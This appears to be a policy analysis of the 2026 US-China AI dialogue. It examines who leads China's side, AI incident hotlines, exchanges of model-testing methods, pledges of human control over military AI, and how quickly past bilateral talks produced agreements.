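Both episodes are often cited as unanswered calls, but the reasons differed. In 2001 officials probably had nothing to say until the leadership had settled its account of the collision, and anyone who picked up the telephone earlier might have contradicted it. In 2023 the ministry chose to refuse the call. Some Chinese officers also object to crisis lines on principle, arguing that the lines make it less dangerous for American planes and ships to operate near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless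 driver.

Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. Having someone there to answer would have helped little in 2001 unless that person had permission to speak, and it would not have helped at all in 2023.

Communication has gone better when Beijing could approve the message in advance. In September 2024 China notified the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The two militaries also hold regular talks on avoiding collisions at sea and in the air. China suspended these talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. In Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the two sides reviewed how well they had followed the rules for encounters and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting,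 annual talks* (2026).

An AI incident would resemble the collision more than the missile test, because nobody would have planned it. To get around this, the leaders could approve the form of the message beforehand. A duty officer at CNCERT might then have standing permission to report, without admitting fault, which system was involved, whether it was still active and that an investigation had begun. But the leadership would have to let a fairly junior official speak to Washington during a crisis, which goes against how Xi has governed.

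An AI line might work better than the military ones because a private company's runaway software would embarrass Beijing less than a spy balloon and would raise no dispute over territory. An American warning to China would also be easier to handle, since whoever answered in Beijing would only have to take down the message and pass it on.

### Exchanging methods for testing models

China's negotiators could probably deliver an exchange of testing methods if the CAC took part. The CAC already requires developers to register public-facing models and test them before release, which no US federal law does. This system gives some support to the view that Asia Society's analysts underrate China's institutions.

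The CAC's tests would tell an American little about whether a model could plan an attack on a power grid. A technical document that its standards committee, TC260, published in 2024 tells developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of the model's answers, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. Developers also need at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and the infringement of people's rights.

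Under the existing system, Beijing can therefore make developers run a test, but so far the tests have mostly covered different issues from the ones Washington cares about. The CAC could change what the tests cover by revising a standard, without a new law, and TC260's working group on AI safety is already writing standards on more severe risks. The gap between expertise and authority is narrower on this commitment than on the other two, because the experts work for a committee that the regulator controls.

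He Lifeng could invite the CAC to send a working group, but Cai Qi would have a say in what it was allowed to share. The laboratories might be easier to talk to. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also tests models, but Washington put it on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would make it awkward to invite. Asia Society's analysts suggest watching for Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as a sign of how Beijing means to approach the talks. Any of these people could explain a method, but none could promise that Chinese developers would have to use it.

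The choice of subject would also affect how much the two sides could exchange. Cyber tests are difficult because the American benchmark is classified and each country hacks the other. Asia Society's analysts think nuclear, chemical and biological risks might be an easier place to start, since neither government wants a model to help a terrorist group. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and it helped the company develop filters whose design other developers can learn from. Technical talks could cover the filters even if the tests had to stay secret.

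Another dispute is over access to models. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model properly without it, and people in Washington are likely to take this as a request for American technology. Exchanging only methods would avoid this problem, because each government would test its own companies' models.

It also needs little verification, since either side can try a method and see whether it works. Checking whether the other government applies it is harder, but the Americans have an advantage because many of the best Chinese models are free to download. CAISI can test them without asking, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025. China cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose developers keep them on their own servers. These evaluations have also become part of the rivalry, so Chinese officials may not see CAISI as a neutral technical partner.

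### Human control of military decisions

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the Chinese version, in which Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding.

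Bessent described a limit on armed forces, while Xinhua reported a general aspiration. Bessent also described two different standards, human involvement in any military decision and a ban on autonomy in major ones. The governments still have to decide which operations count as major, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

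Neither He Lifeng nor the premier could have made this promise. The Chinese army began as the armed wing of the Communist Party in 1927, 22 years before the People's Republic existed, and it still belongs to the party, as Mao insisted it should. The 1982 state constitution gave the armed forces a place in the government by creating a state Central Military Commission, but its members are the same people who sit on the party's commission. The State Council's defence ministry commands no troops.

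The constitution also makes the commission's chairman personally responsible for its decisions, which is known as the chairman responsibility system. Xi makes the final decisions, and the other members advise him. He is the commission's only civilian member, and therefore the only person who leads both the army and the party bodies that direct the ministries.

This makes the military promise the easiest of the three to approve, since one man can do it without asking the CAC or the planners. Putting it into practice inside a headquarters is much harder. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike is formally in control of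 it but has little time to question the recommendation.

An American case shows that formal control may achieve little. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military had aircraft and a boarding party ready to intercept a Chinese ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report behind it and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format that commanders trust. 24ur's *CNN: Umetna inteligenca skoraj povzročila tretjo svetovno vojno* (2026), a Slovenian retelling of a CNN investigation, quotes an unnamed source who said the report had almost started a war.

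The story depends on unnamed sources and may be exaggerated. If it is broadly right, people made every decision in the chain, so the plan would have complied with the understanding Bessent described. People also caught the error, which is an argument for keeping them involved. But a foreign inspector could not have told from outside whether the officers were checking the report or just passing it on.

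### Who is left in the army to talk to?

Defining what human control means in practice would require officers who know how the Chinese military plans operations, and Xi has removed many of the senior ones. The Central Military Commission had seven members after the 2022 party congress. The party purged Li Shangfu in October 2023, Miao Hua in November 2024 and He Weidong in October 2025. On 24 January 2026, state media announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the discipline chief.

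The last two men to fall had been important contacts for American officials. Liu spoke by video with Charles Brown, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in December 2023, when the two militaries were restoring relations after the Pelosi visit. Zhang Youxia met Jake Sullivan in Beijing the following August. American officials who had spent two years getting to know both men would have had to start again in 2026.

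The charges against them may also have made their successors more cautious. The army's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of having "gravely trampled upon and undermined" the chairman responsibility system. The newsletter suggests several possible meanings, from building up too much personal power to tolerating corruption in procurement, and treats rumours that Zhang leaked nuclear secrets to the United States with caution. But even an officer who doubts the rumours can see the danger of being friendly with Americans. Improvising in a negotiation would be riskier still when the party has just accused two superiors of infringing on Xi's authority.

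Xi has not hurried to fill the empty seats, and the newsletter's analysts think he may wait for the new commission that will follow the 2027 congress. For now, the only senior military counterparts available to an American are Zhang Shengmin and the defence minister, Dong Jun. The talks on avoiding collisions show that lower-ranking officers can still work with their American counterparts despite the purges. The published agenda for those talks does not mention AI, though their subject would include a drone ship that came too close to an American destroyer.

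### How much can Xi order?

Xi could tell every agency in the table to cooperate, which is the best reason to doubt that fragmentation will prevent an agreement. His authority is enough when a promise needs only one decision. He could have a set of export controls suspended after the Busan meeting, and in Lima he could commit China to human control of nuclear weapons without consulting the CAC.

Xi's orders work less well when keeping a promise depends on information from people who would be blamed for the problem. An AI company that had lost control of a model might not report it, hoping nobody would notice, just as officials in Wuhan left the disease-reporting system unused in 2019. The military purges also suggest limits to his control. He has chaired the Central Military Commission since 2012, yet by the party's own account his deputies there were undermining him.

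He also cannot create expertise by order. Even if he gave MOFCOM full authority over the AI talks, it would still need the CAC's engineers, and Asia Society's analysts say the planning agency (NDRC) can already step in above MOFCOM when a case involves strategic technology. But the same analysts think the dialogue might push Beijing to concentrate its scattered testing capacity in a few of the institutions that belong to its AI safety association and give them more power, which would narrow the gap.

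Sheehan expects each country to take the important steps on AI safety at home and for its own reasons, at least for now, and he thinks it unlikely that either will act because the other has promised to. He seems right about testing. The CAC has good reason to find out whether Chinese models can help hackers, because the hackers may attack Chinese companies, whether or not He Lifeng promises that it will.

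Incident warnings are different, because a warning is useless unless the other government receives it. Sheehan himself counts communication about emerging risks among the uses of talks. Military decisions fall between the two. Each army has its own reason to keep officers in charge, since a machine's mistake could start a war its leaders did not want. But each also fears being slower than the other, so its restraint will depend partly on what it believes the other is doing.

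## How much does the choice of counterpart affect the speed of an agreement?

A negotiator's authority at home matters most after two governments have reached an agreement. The dates of earlier US-China talks allow a rough check of whether it also helps governments agree sooner.

### How long earlier talks took

The table shows the time from the day the two presidents agreed to talk, or announced a deal, to the first meeting of their assigned officials and to the first written result.

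| Talks | Presidents' agreement | Chinese lead | Months to first meeting | Months to first written result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Geneva | November 2023 | Yang Tao, Foreign Ministry department head | 6 | 12 (Lima statement on nuclear weapons) |
| AI dialogue | May 2026 | He Lifeng, vice premier | 4 | 4½ (September summit texts) |
| Commercial hacking | September 2015 | Meng Jianzhu, party security chief, then the public security minister | 2 | 0 (the deal itself) |
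| Trade war | December 2018 | Liu He, vice premier | 2 | 13½ (first-phase trade deal) |
| Fentanyl | November 2023 | Wang Xiaohong, public security minister | 2½ | 9 (Chinese controls on three chemicals) |

Five cases are too few for statistics, and they are not all independent, since Biden and Xi approved the Geneva talks and the fentanyl group at the same meeting near San Francisco. The written results also range from the first-phase trade deal, a long legal text with purchase targets and an enforcement procedure, to the AI results of September 2026, which fill a few lines.

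Every case in the table also reached a first meeting, since talks that never took place have no interval to measure. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports, for example, that the second round of the Geneva dialogue was scheduled but never began after Trump returned to office.

### The case for the counterpart

If rank and access to Xi determine how quickly talks move, those led by senior or trusted officials should start and finish sooner. The 2015 hacking agreement is the best example. That August the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen trade secrets, and Xi was due in Washington the following month. He sent Meng Jianzhu, a Politburo member who headed the party's commission for the police, courts and security services, as his special envoy. Meng was in Washington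 from 9 to 12 September with officials from China's police, state security, justice system and internet regulator, and met the national security adviser, the homeland security secretary and the FBI director. Thirteen days later Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain.

Meng oversaw most of the civilian agencies that would have to act, an advantage He Lifeng lacks on AI. But Meng did not control the army, and the best-known Chinese hackers Washington had charged by then were army officers. The agreement's effect is also disputed. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014, more than a year before Meng's trip. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

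The trade war is the best evidence that a trusted, knowledgeable negotiator doesn't guarantee a quick agreement. Liu He had Xi's confidence and knew the subject, yet the deal took more than a year. Some of that time went into writing a long text, but much of it went on reversals that Liu could not prevent. In May 2018 he agreed a joint statement with Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, and ten days later the White House announced that it would go ahead with tariffs. A year after that, Reuters reported that Beijing had sent back a draft of nearly 150 pages after deleting promises to change Chinese laws. This suggests that even a trusted envoy can negotiate terms that the leadership later refuses.

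The November 2023 summit comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Biden and Xi approved several sets of talks on the same day. The two countries' top generals spoke five weeks later, the fentanyl group met after eleven weeks, and the AI experts met after twenty-six. The presidents and the American administration were the same in each case, but the Chinese officials leading the talks were different. Wang Xiaohong, who led on fentanyl, ran the police and could act against chemical suppliers, whereas Yang Tao, who led on AI, had no authority over any AI agency.

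That fits the theory, but the subjects differed in other ways too. China had cut off military and anti-drug contacts in August 2022, so the officials in both cases were reviving earlier contacts and knew what they wanted to discuss. The AI officials had no earlier agenda. Washington also made a concession on drugs, lifting trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute at the time of the summit, but offered nothing similar on AI.

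### A standing channel did not hurry the AI talks

The first session of the AI dialogue in 2026 took four months, even though economic officials were already helping to set up the dialogue in May and He Lifeng and Bessent were in regular contact. A regular channel with agreed protocol ought to make a new subject easier to start, so a quicker first session would have been expected. In July the two men spoke by video for more than an hour. The accounts of the call reported in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* covered rare earths, farm purchases and the new trade and investment boards, but not AI.

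The Board of Trade, which was clearly He Lifeng's responsibility, moved no faster. It also came out of the May summit, and it held its first formal meeting six months later, on 13 November. The comparison is a little unfair because the trade teams had worked on it in the meantime, but it doesn't suggest that moving a subject into this channel speeds it up.

Beijing was still choosing its officials in late July, after the date by which Bessent had expected talks. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of counterpart caused a delay. If Bessent's forecast was realistic, a quicker decision could have saved about two months. But the official Beijing eventually chose had been available all along, and he met Bessent on the eve of a summit for which the trade teams would have met anyway, so Beijing may have had no reason to decide sooner.

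### Summits, mistrust and Washington

If summit dates set the pace, written results should cluster around the presidents' meetings, whoever leads the talks. Three of the five first results did: the hacking agreement, the Lima statement and the AI texts of September 2026. The trade deal is a partial exception, because losing its planned summit delayed it but did not prevent it. Trump had hoped to sign it with Xi at a summit in Chile in November 2019, but Chile cancelled the event because of protests, and Trump signed it with Liu at the White House two months later. The fentanyl controls of August 2024 were not close to any summit.

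Summits explain the timing better than anything else here, though governments also save up results to announce at them, so a result announced there may have been ready earlier. Summits do not explain all of it, since United Daily News put the next AI session on 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen summit. It also reported that the two teams had been settling the agenda and the list of participants over several rounds, online and in person, which looks more like ordinary staff work than a response to a summit deadline.

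Mistrust explains less about the pace of agreements than it seems to. The quickest deal in the table came a few months after Washington disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people, which American officials blamed on China. Relations were bad, but the threat of sanctions gave Beijing a reason to hurry.

Mistrust does explain why talks break off. In May 2014 China suspended a joint cyber working group after the United States indicted five Chinese army officers. The two climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, had known each other for years, and few American and Chinese officials have had a warmer working relationship. In November 2021 they agreed to set up a working group. Their relationship did not prevent China from suspending climate talks nine months later over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the envoys had to relaunch the group in November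 2023.

If delays instead come from politics in Washington, talks should stall when American policy changes, whoever sits on the Chinese side. Liu He's abandoned statement of May 2018 and the Geneva dialogue both fit that pattern. A week after the Geneva meeting, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research school RSIS, warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. That administration let them lapse for more than a year, and no Chinese lead, however senior, could have kept them going.

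American opinion on the new dialogue is still divided. When Trump returned from Beijing in May, Semafor found that Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to them, while Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, thought they would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. A Chinese negotiator has to guess how much of what Bessent offers will hold if opinion in Washington changes, and may reasonably wait to find out.

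More than one of these explanations can apply to the same agreement. In 2015 Xi had an unusually well-placed envoy, faced a credible threat of sanctions and was two weeks away from a summit, and nobody can say how fast the talks would have gone with only one of these factors.

### What He Lifeng's channel offers

He Lifeng and Bessent met near Seoul in May, spoke in July, met in New York in September and spoke again on 6 November. That is four contacts in six months, compared with a single session of the Geneva dialogue. Fudan's analysts thought in May that the trade teams had taken over AI because their channel was relatively frequent and stable.

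Beijing also seems less willing to cut off economic talks than other kinds. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it announced eight cancellations and suspensions, covering military contacts, drugs, crime, illegal migration and climate. None affected an economic dialogue. AI talks held within the economic channel might therefore continue through a dispute that would end them in another channel.

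The channel's other advantage is that its negotiators can trade one subject for another. Fentanyl shows how much this can speed up an agreement. The working group under Wang Xiaohong took nine months to produce controls on three chemicals. In the autumn of 2025 the drug came up in He Lifeng's trade talks instead, because Trump had imposed a 20 percent tariff over it. Trump agreed to halve the tariff at Busan on 30 October, and eleven days later China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America. The earlier work probably made this easier, but the tariff cut clearly gave China a reason to act quickly.

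So far the AI talks have not had a bargain like that. China has most wanted relief from American export controls, but Greer said in September that those controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Fudan's analysts had predicted that putting trade officials in charge would steer the dialogue towards trade issues, including export controls.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues for keeping chip controls separate from AI safety and rejects any deal that exchanges chips for safety promises. In his account, the Americans took technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the controls lifted. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, would go further and tighten them during the talks. According to Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site,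 Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations disagrees. He considers the controls an act of aggression that has failed to stop Chinese AI, and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact.

Singer's position would probably lead to a better technical discussion and Mallaby's to a faster agreement, because Mallaby's would give Beijing a reason to hurry. But Mallaby's would also give Beijing a reason to hold back on safety until it was offered enough in return.

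Negotiating AI alongside trade has drawbacks even when chips are off the agenda. The September round covered tariff cuts, the two new boards and an extension of the trade truce as well as AI, according to a Chinese-language report of the commerce ministry's briefing in National Business Daily. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that Bessent hoped for a "bigger deal" and complained about China's farm purchases. The officials who would have to settle what counts as an AI incident also have to settle soybean and tariff issues before the truce expires.

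### The November chip rule

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to facilities selling significant computing capacity to companies based in China. Most sales of such chips to five countries where Washington fears diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, also require a licence. The department issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

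The American who leads the AI dialogue therefore runs one of the departments behind the rule. Greer could keep chips off the agenda, but He Lifeng's side would still have them in mind. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* described a tacit understanding that had helped preserve the truce, in which Washington refrained from new technology restrictions while China kept supplying minerals. The Institute for Progress had estimated that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027.

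The US rule on overseas computing may soon affect Chinese developers. People quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) say Zhipu's next flagship model could slip into 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas computing. Some foreign data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

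According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), MOFCOM, which announces the AI talks, said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures. None followed straight away, and on 24 November the ministry extended until 27 January its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Beijing wants to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule first, The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported.

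The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The AI session that United Daily News had reported was due two days later. Neither government appears to have said whether it took place. But neither has announced a cancellation, whereas China suspended talks openly in 2014 and 2022. The chip dispute may have affected what the two sides were willing to say to each other more than whether they met.

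Divisions in Washington add to the uncertainty. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, but on 20 November he played down the disagreement and said all officials were following Trump's instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Xi's team now needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration. Bessent is the obvious person to start with, which gives Beijing another reason to keep He Lifeng in the job.

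### Ding, the Foreign Ministry or the CAC

The other possible leads would each remove one source of delay and add another.

| Chinese lead | What might go faster | What might go slower |
|---|---|---|
| He Lifeng | Scheduling, access to Xi, bargains across subjects | Anything that competes with the truce or needs agencies outside his portfolio |
| Ding Xuexiang | Decisions involving chips, the planning agency (NDRC) or the science ministry (MOST) | Arranging meetings, keeping chip controls off the agenda |
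| Foreign Ministry | Work on global rules, talks during a tariff dispute | Getting other agencies to act |
| CAC | Exchanging methods for testing models | Anything involving the police, the army or industry |

Ding could settle questions in Beijing that He Lifeng would have to refer to someone else. But Ding's rank would make each meeting harder to arrange, and because he runs China's chip programme, he would find it difficult to take part in talks that left American chip controls off the agenda. Washington would risk hearing the same complaint about those controls that it heard in Geneva, this time from a more powerful official.

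Xi could also send someone of Ding's standing on a short trip with a single task, as he did with Meng in 2015. Meng had four days and a deadline, and lower-ranking ministers ran the regular dialogue afterwards. Ding has already travelled as Xi's special representative, and a single visit would avoid the question of who his permanent American counterpart should be. The visit would help most if the two sides had a specific text to finish, such as a definition of an AI incident, and little if they were still deciding what to discuss.

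The Foreign Ministry has an AI coordinator and does not have to handle trade issues such as soybeans. The Geneva talks, which it led, took longer to reach a first meeting than any others in the table, though American officials had also wanted little from them. Moving the dialogue to the ministry would not separate it from the chip dispute, since the ministry's spokesman condemned the November rule on the same day as MOFCOM. It would also put AI among the diplomatic contacts that Beijing has been more willing to suspend.

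CAC engineers could probably begin comparing tests with American experts without waiting for a tariff deal. Their natural partner would be CAISI, the American testing centre. Because CAISI belongs to the department that issues the chip rules, this technical channel would not be entirely separate from the trade dispute, though it would be less exposed than He Lifeng's. The CAC's inexperience with foreign governments could also slow the channel down.

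Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia reported. The timing of leaders' meetings is the easiest influence on pace to test. If it matters most, the next written result on AI should appear in Miami or at the next leaders' meeting, with He Lifeng still leading the Chinese side. A change of Chinese lead would be more informative, because the same AI dialogue would continue for the first time with the same American administration but a different Chinese official.
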